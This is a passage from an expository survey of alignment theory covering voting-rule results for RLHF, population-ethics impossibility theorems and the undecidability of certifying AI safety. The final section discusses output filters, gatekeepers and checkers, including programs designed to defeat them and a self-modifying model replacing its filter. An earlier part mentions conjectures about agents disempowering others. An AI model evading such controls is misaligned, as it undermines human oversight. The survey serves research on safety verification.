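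The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two answers are nearly identical, so getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. The weights depend mostly on comparisons between very different answers, including those that annotators dispute.

### Ways to restore unanimity

Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their examples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the example has d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to give each answer in a dataset its own reward would respect unanimity on that dataset, but it might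 not generalise well to new answers.

Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Using only the majority's verdict on each pair secures pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that in their setting every rule based only on these verdicts violates Pareto optimality. Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to PO, counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. Among the answers that some choice of weights can rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, it puts the one with the highest count first. It fills each later place in the same way. This rule satisfies both conditions, and a computer can apply it in a reasonable time. It requires the majority's verdict on each pair and a record of which verdicts are unanimous, which developers would usually have to estimate from a sample. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it trains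 better models.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) meets the same two conditions with linear programming, a method for optimising under constraints. A second version of the method removes enough majority verdicts to break any circles, but never a unanimous one. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, a condition on how to rank an answer that beats every other by majority vote.

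Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. They prove that a reward model with linear weights respects every unanimous preference, even on unseen answers, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, and at least two annotators have different preferences. Under these conditions, an annotator's loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights toward that preference could bring them closer to every annotator's weights and so reduce the loss.

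Developers can rescale the distances, but real comparisons are unlikely to cover all directions evenly. Pairwise majority consistency can also fail under these conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is always desirable, because if 51 per cent of annotators have one set of weights and 49 per cent have another, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set and ignore the second.

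With many annotators, complete agreement is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that violated unanimity could then rank an answer above one that was better on all three.

### How much value RLHF can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a bad ranking matters to the people who use the model, which conditions like unanimity don't show. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each person's choices follow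 a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities. As before, β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more.

They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) when there are many possible answers. This bound is roughly β/2, or about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose a fifth of the population values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β at 5, the minority picks the special answer 99 per cent of the time and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also win half their comparisons with each other. Nothing in the data therefore shows that the special answer is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08.

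People's mistakes make this limit less severe because they reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another, as the Boltzmann-rational diner's did. If everyone always picked the option they valued more, the comparisons would contain no such information, and the Borda count's distortion would be infinite.

When nothing limits how far training can change the model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the general limit. That square is about 6.4 when β is 5. In practice, developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, which can make the distortion grow exponentially with β.

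For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, A, B and C. Two people in every 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. On average, A is worth about 500 times as much as B. But if nearly all the comparisons are against C, the reward model ranks A and B by how often they beat C. Both rarely do, but B wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it. If the original model almost never produces C and has to stay close to its old behaviour, A and B are the only options left for RLHF, which then favours B.

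This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the original model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies this mismatch for a version of RLHF that limits how high or low rewards can go. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

### Rules that return a probability distribution

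Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a rule need not choose one best answer. Language models' responses are already somewhat random, so a rule could output a probability for each answer. On a controversial question, this might be fairer than always giving the same side's view. A rule could also choose several answers that together reflect what people want, and the model could list them all in one response.

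The best-studied rule of the first kind is the maximal lottery. It sets probabilities so that, compared with any other way of choosing an answer, people prefer its answer at least as often as not. For Jo, Kim and Lee, each option gets probability 1/3. In the 23-voter example, A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. If one option beats every other by majority vote, it gets probability 1. The rule doesn't have to put the options in order, so circular majorities don't produce a contradiction.

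*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested RLHF on a simulated population with circular preferences between colours. The trained policy always returned the same colour, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it over the others.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to training. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time, instead of fitting rewards. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the general limit, so no method can guarantee lower distortion when each person makes one comparison. This holds whatever people's utilities are, whichever pairs they compare and however close the model must stay to the original. The proof compares the trained policy with the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The trained policy wins at least half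 the time, which it couldn't do if its average utility were too far below its rival's.

The guarantee is about the average over all users, so a policy can meet it and still serve some of them badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. It assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and applies the methods to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and language model answers. Maximal lotteries are also still sensitive to near-copies of an answer, though not to exact copies.

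### Asking for more, and from whom

Some of these limits come from asking each person for a single comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which single comparisons were not enough to tell whether everyone was indifferent between two answers or half the population strongly preferred each one. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue aims other than the highest total, such as treating people more equally. For example, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same total value as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a developer might prefer the first because it is more equal. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

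The choice of annotators also matters. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing them with the methods that governments use to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats this as a statistical learning problem, in which the system has to use a sample of person-issue pairs to make decisions that represent the whole population's preferences.

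Developers can also drop the assumption that everyone must get the same model. Some researchers train several reward models for groups with different views, and others adapt a shared model to each user using a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a model can adapt to each user from judgements that affect everyone. A model could explain a maths problem in whatever way each student likes, but helping one user build a bomb would endanger other people.

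## Population ethics theorems and uncertain objectives

Voting rules and Harsanyi's weighted sum combine the interests of a fixed group of people. Some decisions, such as a government's climate policy or a hospital's rationing of fertility treatment, also affect who will exist. Population ethics asks how to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers have proved that no ranking can meet all the conditions on certain short lists, even though most people find each condition plausible. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) concludes from these theorems that an AI system making high-stakes decisions should not maximise a strict objective function, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes.

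### Parfit's argument

Welfare here means how good a whole life is for the person living it, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living. The average principle ranks outcomes by average welfare, so it implies that if everyone is in agony, adding people who suffer slightly less makes things better. The total principle ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. It implies that for any population of ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) he imagines that the people in the larger population never suffer, but have only muzak and potatoes to enjoy.

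Rejecting the total principle isn't enough to avoid this conclusion. Parfit's argument compares three outcomes, here with invented numbers:

| Outcome | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion at 100 | 100 | 100 billion |
| A+ | 1 billion at 100 and 1 billion at 10 | 55 | 110 billion |
| B | 2 billion at 60 | 60 | 120 billion |

Parfit supposes that the extra people in A+ live in the Americas before anyone has crossed the Atlantic, so the inequality involves no injustice. Their lives are worth living and their existence harms nobody. It is hard to believe that the world would have been better without them, so A+ seems no worse than A. B seems better than A+, because a billion people lose 40 each and a billion worse-off people gain 50 each. If both judgments are right, B can't be worse than A. But most people think it is worse, so at least one of the three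 beliefs must be false.

Repeating the steps adds two billion people at 6 to B, then brings all four billion to 36. Each round doubles the population and cuts average welfare by 40 per cent. After nine rounds there are 512 billion people at about 1, and after twenty there are about a million billion people below 0.004.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes, this version of the argument reaches its conclusion only if all populations are comparable. Without that assumption, B could be no worse than A and a later population no worse than B, yet that later population could be worse than A. Gustaf Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* closes this gap by also making the original people better off. If they have 101 in A+ instead of 100, A+ seems better than A, and B still seems better than A+. "Better than" carries over from one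 step to the next, so the vast population at the end is better than A.

### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius turned arguments of this kind into theorems. One of the simplest, as Eckersley presents it, proves that no ranking satisfies these four conditions:

- Quality: some population of equally and extremely well-off people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
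- Dominance addition: an outcome doesn't get worse if everyone in it becomes better off and more people with lives worth living are added.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people and any lower level of welfare, there is some number of people at the lower level for whom equality would be worthwhile. Moving everyone to a chosen level in between would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
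- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

Suppose a billion people at 100 satisfy the quality condition, and a welfare of 3 or less counts as barely worth living.

1. Raise the billion to 101 and add a vast number of people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is no worse than the original billion.
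2. If the number added is large enough, then by inequality aversion it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2.
3. By egalitarian dominance, it is better for everyone to be at 3.
4. By the quality condition, the original billion are at least as good as everyone at 3.

Steps 2 to 4 together imply that the original billion are better than the enlarged population, which step 1 denies.

Someone might reject dominance addition because adding worse-off people creates inequality. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, proves an impossibility theorem that does not assume dominance addition. The theorem has five conditions, and for each one, some rule violates it and satisfies the other four.

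| Condition | Rule that violates only this condition |
|---|---|
| Adding some group of very well-off people is at least as good as adding any number of people whose lives are barely worth living | Total principle |
| Adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives | Critical-level principle: subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare, then add up the results |
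| A loss for the best off can be outweighed if enough of the worst off gain and everyone ends up equal | Rank by the best-off person alone |
| Lifting one person from just below zero to just above it can't outweigh a fall from very high to barely positive welfare for some large enough number of people | Rank by the worst-off person alone |
| Egalitarian dominance | Treat all populations as equally good |

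For example, if the critical level is 10, adding ten people at welfare level 5 counts as 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at −10 counts as −20. The principle therefore ranks adding the one person with a bad life above adding the ten people.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, weakens the conditions further. A ranking may now imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but not a worse version in which the larger population also includes people in agony. The total principle implies this worse version. A billion people at welfare −100 and 201 billion at welfare 1 have a total welfare of 101 billion, slightly more than the 100 billion for a billion people at welfare 100. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in this theorem.

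Comparing welfare between people offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but not around Arrhenius's results, which hold even if everyone's welfare can be measured and compared perfectly.

### Why Eckersley wants uncertain objectives

Eckersley's examples of high-stakes systems include autonomous weapons, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants, and software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. Britain's National Health Service already uses a single measure for such choices, the years of life a treatment adds, weighted by their quality. Any measure that ranks all outcomes violates at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

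Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant once the population grew much larger. A designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

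Eckersley instead proposes making the objective uncertain, using either a partial ordering or a probability distribution over rankings. A partial ordering leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. A probability distribution might give a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another and a 30 per cent chance that it is worse.

### The two uncertainty theorems

In Eckersley's theorem about partial orderings, each condition requires one outcome to be at least as good as another, and these requirements form a circle. A partial ordering that never contradicts them must leave at least two of the comparisons unranked. If a system left open only whether the billion people at 100 are at least as good as the vast population at 3, the other three comparisons would settle the question by putting the vast population ahead. Two gaps are enough in this example, since the system could leave the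 original billion unranked against both the enlarged population and the vast population at 3.

Under the theorem about probabilities, if the circle has m steps, the system must give at least one condition a probability of 1/m or more of being violated. With four steps the minimum is 1/4, because every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities add up to at least 1. A system can reach this minimum by giving a probability of 1/4 to each of four rankings that violate different conditions. The minimum shrinks as the circle gets longer, so a system could be 99 per cent sure of each step in a hundred-step argument.

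Neither theorem shows that an uncertain objective satisfies the conditions. If a condition requires one outcome to be at least as good as another, a system that leaves them unranked fails to meet it, though less badly than one that ranks them in the wrong order. Arrhenius's theorems of 1999 and 2011 already allow for incomparable populations, so no partial ordering fully satisfies their conditions.

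A designer also needs a reason to leave particular comparisons open. Late in life, Parfit suggested that B and A+ might be only imprecisely comparable, because the best things in life would be slightly worse in B. In his version, the move from A+ to B takes people at welfare levels 101 and 95 to 99. Arrhenius replies that the best-off people lose less than the others gain, and that the losses and gains can be in the same goods, so the comparison need not involve a conflict between different values that would make it imprecise.

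Probabilities create a further problem when the system has to act. With the four equally likely rankings, each of the four required comparisons has a 75 per cent chance of being correct. A system that chose between these outcomes two at a time, always taking the one more likely to be better, would cycle, like the majority votes of Jo, Kim and Lee. Eckersley suggests that a system should act only if the option most likely to be best leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the system saw all four outcomes together, each would have a 25 per cent chance of being best, so it would ask. But if it saw them two at a time, one would lead by 75 per cent to 25, so a required margin below 50 percentage points would still allow the cycle. If the system instead combined the rankings into a single score, it would have a complete ranking again, and Arrhenius's theorems would apply.

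Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents whose objectives are uncertain will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. An agent unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare might want control of the world's resources either way. In the off-switch game, uncertainty made the robot defer only because the robot expected to learn from the human's decision.

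### Systems that hardly affect who exists

Two of the theorem's conditions, quality and dominance addition, apply only when comparing populations of different sizes. If every option contains the same number of people, the total principle satisfies the other two conditions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid a strict objective function in a system that, for example, schedules laboratory tests without noticeably affecting births.

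Eckersley replies that small decisions can add up, and that other competing goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, probably lead to similar theorems. Researchers have proved such theorems about the fairness of risk scores. But competing goods don't always lead to an impossibility. Parfit points out that someone who values both equality and total benefit may have to decide which matters more in a given case, and that this involves no inconsistency. The paradox arises because people's overall judgements about pairs of outcomes contradict each other. Extending Eckersley's argument to another area requires a proof that overall judgements contradict each other there too.

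Even when numbers vary, the troubling cases may never arise. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, mention that rules that imply the conclusion may agree with rules that avoid it on every feasible choice. Parfit would not have accepted this as a defence of a moral principle. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters must regard the painless destruction of all life as the best outcome, and this counts against the view even if nobody can bring that outcome about. Feasibility matters a great deal to a designer, however, because a hospital's software will never choose between a population of a billion and one of a million billion, though a far more capable system might.

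### Acting without a complete ranking

A system can act without a complete ranking by choosing any option that is not worse than another available one. When several options remain, Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, keep searching, treat the options as equally good or do more research, but admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing also affects who will exist. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* quotes the philosopher John Broome on this problem: "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out". Choosing at random could lead the system through a series of swaps to something worse than it started with. This is the usual objection to incomplete preferences, and the system would need a rule like the one Thornley relies on to avoid it.

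### Giving up a condition

A designer can keep a complete ranking by rejecting a condition. One candidate is the assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any other, which Thomas and Erik Carlson have challenged. Perhaps no number of slight improvements could make an oyster's life as good as a life with love and autonomy. If so, a ranking that puts such higher goods first and uses lesser pleasures only to break ties would satisfy all five of the 2011 conditions. Parfit considered a similar view in 1986, on which losing Mozart's music would make the world worse however much people gained in exchange. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy, since Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart and other composers are nearly as good as Haydn.

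This escape is less useful for choices under uncertainty, and most public policy choices are of that kind, as Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) note in *Population ethics under risk*. Replacing a slight loss with a slight increase in the risk of a large loss brings back the impossibility without the assumption about small steps.

The other obvious candidate is the condition that forbids the Repugnant Conclusion. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that the intuition against the conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. In a more cautious statement, Zuber and 28 other researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, but they don't endorse the conclusion itself. Their reasons differ. Some think the intuition is unreliable because people can't easily grasp very large numbers, may imagine themselves among the well-off, and may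 picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit also came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

If Zuber and colleagues are right, an objective function isn't unfit for high-stakes use just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They don't agree on which theory to adopt, so Eckersley's worry about building a disputed answer into a machine remains. The worry also applies to partial orderings, because someone has to decide which comparisons the machine will leave open.

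## Undecidability and the certification of safe AI systems

Designers who have settled what an AI system should do still need to know whether it will do it. The ideal tool would be a program that takes any system's code and correctly reports whether the system is safe, but Turing's halting theorem implies that no such program exists. The theorem doesn't justify some writers' conclusion that nobody can certify an advanced AI system, because it applies to checkers that must work on every program, and a designer may need to certify only one.

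### From a safety checker to a halting checker

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. If the program stops, running it will show that. A program that is still running after a million steps may stop later or never.

Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program halts when run on its own code. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input, runs the checker on it, and loops forever if the answer is yes or halts if the answer is no. When G runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker exists.

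*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no checker can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't cause harm, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I. A checker that worked for every program would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

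Henry Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never outputs an insult" is one example. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can easily determine.

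The proof uses the same trick. A program that loops forever without output never outputs an insult. Given a program Q that outputs an insult, we can write a program that runs T on I and then behaves like Q. This new program outputs an insult only if T halts on I, so a checker for insults would again solve the halting problem.

### What "every program" leaves open

These theorems show that every checker fails on some program, but not that any one program defeats every checker. For a given program and input, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "harmful" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which.

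Certifying that a program is safe can be very difficult. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Other programs are easy to certify, such as one that adds two numbers and stops.

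The proofs also assume a checker that always gives a definite answer. A checker that can answer "unknown" might never be wrong, because it could give that answer about G. The same limits apply to Nayebi's result that no general procedure can decide whether a modified agent will stay corrigible.

To apply their theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that they prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". A machine that can run any program need not follow it with a harmful act. For example, a service could isolate and run any code its users submit and report only how many steps it took, without ever reaching a harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence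 useless against problems like epidemics and climate change. This may be true, but computability theory doesn't establish what useful work requires.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a question that is undecidable for a class of programs can still be easy to answer for many programs in that class.

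### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem and concludes that designers should build systems from a few components with a proven property, combined only in ways that preserve it, rather than try to verify arbitrary models after training. This method yields infinitely many systems that all have the property.

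In one example from Melo and colleagues, a network outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw number might be 1.3 or −0.2, which makes no sense as a probability. A final step that forces the number between 0 and 1 solves this, whatever the network has learned. More generally, they assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A filter runs the judge on everything the model produces and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts.

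The filter works only if the model halts, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a further limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter, or a time penalty that eventually exceeds any reward the agent could earn. A counter outside the agent works regardless of the agent's goals, but the penalty works only if the agent maximises the penalised reward.

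If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length, someone could in principle check it by trying every input. But even 100 bits of input allow more than 10³⁰ possibilities, so Melo and colleagues describe alignment in this case as decidable but intractable. Without a fixed input length, safety can be undecidable even for systems that always halt. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output something forbidden if T has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if T never halts.

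Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned, and that the same method could produce a provably misaligned one. Their approach leaves the hardest part to whoever writes the judge function. A judge that examines outputs one at a time could miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as a theft made up of small payments. The filter also needs an acceptable fallback for every situation, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a car at high speed.

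Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system doesn't provide a method for checking all of them, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that no such method exists. A designer with only one system to check may not need a general method. The more serious objection is that an advanced system might modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next modification" and proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

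This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem again concerns programs as a class, not each program individually. Suppose a model rewrites itself every night but can't alter the filter around it. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but every output still has to pass the filter. The guarantee is lost if the system can replace the filter. If it must first prove that the replacement is trustworthy, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that proof.

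### Why no rulebook covers every safe program

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that uses a rulebook to decide from the code whether each program may run. A rulebook is checkable if every program it approves has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a verifier can always check in finite time. The certificate can be any finite length and take any amount of time to find. A rulebook is sound if it approves only permitted programs, and complete if it approves every permitted program.

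The simplest requirement is that a program never perform a certain forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. No checkable rulebook for this requirement is both sound and complete. The program "run T on I, then open the safe" is safe exactly when T never halts on I. With a sound and complete rulebook, one could run T on I while searching for a certificate that this program is safe. If T halts, the run ends, and if it doesn't, the search finds a certificate. This procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

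A rulebook of unsafe programs, by contrast, can be sound and complete. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and the verifier runs the program for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that two other requirements have no sound and complete rulebook, either of the programs that meet them or of the programs that violate them. The first requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and the second requires it to eventually answer every request. For the second requirement, a finite record can't show that every future request will be answered, or that a request still waiting never will be.

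Every sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one about as long as the verifier's code. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes an unsafe action if it finds one. A sound verifier therefore can't accept any certificate for it, because the program would find that certificate and act unsafely. The program searches forever without taking the unsafe action, so it is safe but can't be certified.

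A gatekeeper can still avoid admitting any unsafe program by rejecting every program it can't certify. It will then reject some safe programs too, which may matter little if the assistant can write another version that does the same job. If the gatekeeper instead admits every program in which it hasn't found a violation, it will admit some unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle formalizes this choice by separating programs the gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit or reject. The gatekeeper can do its job perfectly if some checkable set contains all the programs it must admit and no forbidden ones.

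A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the permitted number of steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached before the program's time runs out is wrong.

Programs like these have to be designed to defeat the checker, and ordinary programs are far easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. However, random programs are a poor guide to code written by a capable agent, especially one trying to get past the checker.

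### The assumptions behind the "Alignment Trap"

Other researchers accept that verification is possible in principle but argue that it takes too long, or that safe systems are too rare to find. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes both claims and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

The argument about computing time starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao constructs a policy that takes a combination of values as input and acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely if it is false. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations. Checking this is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to verify, but no known method is fast for every formula.

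The proof needs a checker that can handle the hardest policies and detect a single failure among the 2ᵐ possible inputs, where m is the number of variables. With 30 variables, that is a failure rate of about one in a billion. Someone who tested 3,000 random inputs and found no failures could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, however many variables there were. That would be enough for anyone willing to accept a failure rate of one in a thousand.

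Yao replies that society will demand failure rates of one in a billion from powerful systems, and that such systems will seek out the rare cases where they fail. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests, because about three billion would be needed and they would reveal little about inputs chosen by an adversary. But Yao's argument is about inputs, and the hardness proof also depends on which policy is being checked. Designers don't have to build the policies that are hardest to check, though they may not know whether training has produced one.

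The claim that safe systems are rare depends even more on its assumptions. In one theorem, Yao assumes that exactly one function is safe. Three bits of input give eight possible inputs and 256 yes-or-no functions, so only 1 in 256 would be safe. But if a wrong answer is dangerous on only one of the eight inputs, half of the functions are safe.

In another theorem, Yao states that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. In the proof, Yao treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters. But if a network's margin is above the required minimum, continuity implies that it stays above the minimum after any small enough change to the parameters. The safe settings around such a network therefore have a volume greater than zero.

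Yao also argues that the volume remains zero when some failures are acceptable, but the proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, which is backwards. Yao's own simulation contradicts the result, since 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies had a hazard probability below 1 per cent.

Another theorem, that training almost never reaches a safe system, assumes as an axiom that safe parameter settings are extremely rare. Even if they are, training does not choose settings at random. Almost no random settings make a network good at recognising cats, but training finds some that do.

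In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses hardness results more cautiously. Checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, and it is harder still for one idealised kind of transformer, the network type behind language models. Großmann concludes that no general procedure can certify that a system is aligned in every setting where it might be used, but grants that these are worst-case results and that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify.

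### Ordinary software and trained networks

Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, but engineers still verify some of it by restricting which programs they accept. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the verifier for eBPF programs, which run inside the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. Another example is proof-carrying code, where each program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks. When a verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer can often rewrite it in a form that passes, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop. The theorem therefore creates extra work but seldom prevents engineers from producing the software they need.

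This approach is harder to apply to trained neural networks. They usually halt, but nobody wrote their parameters with a proof in mind, and an engineer can't simply rewrite the part a verifier can't handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of current tools. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer.

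The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when those bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network copies an input between 0 and 1 into two neurons and outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range would bound it between −1 and 1, which is too loose to prove that it stays below 0.6. If the tool splits the inputs into those below and above 0.5, the bounds in each half become −0.5 and 0.5, which proves the property. α,β-CROWN uses much tighter bounds, but larger networks can still require a huge number of splits.

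The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and its tasks were to determine whether small changes to a given image's pixels could change the label. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two small vision transformers as test cases to encourage work on verifying transformers. Each had only about 70,000 parameters and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly. Language models have billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. They also note that many methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a borderline case can come out differently when the network runs.

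Many of these properties are also narrow. A proof that a classifier's label for one photograph of a stop sign stays the same under tiny changes does not apply to the next photograph. Verification can cover more when a network has few inputs. In one task, a network with 275 parameters and six inputs represents a controlled quadcopter, and the aim is to prove that the controller keeps it stable throughout a given region.

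Certifying a system by testing it on examples is also difficult. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many labelled examples it takes to show that a learned function is exactly the intended one. A few are enough for some functions, but adding a single extra gate to a simple circuit can make the number grow exponentially with input size. They prove a similar result for transformers. This matters because trained networks usually have far more capacity than their task needs.

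For a language model, it is also unclear what to prove, since nobody can express "gives honest advice" as a condition on numbers. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around the model. For example, a small program could block any payment above £100 that a person hasn't approved, whatever the model has learned. But it would not stop the model from persuading that person to approve a payment they shouldn't.

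## Whether researchers counted these theorems as progress

Engineers still verify software despite Rice's theorem, which helped them see why they had to restrict the programs they accept. It is less clear whether the theorems about AI alignment have been as useful. Evidence could come from later papers that name which of a theorem's conditions they drop, research programmes that change course because of a theorem, and referees or funders who give credit for one.

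### Papers that name the condition they drop

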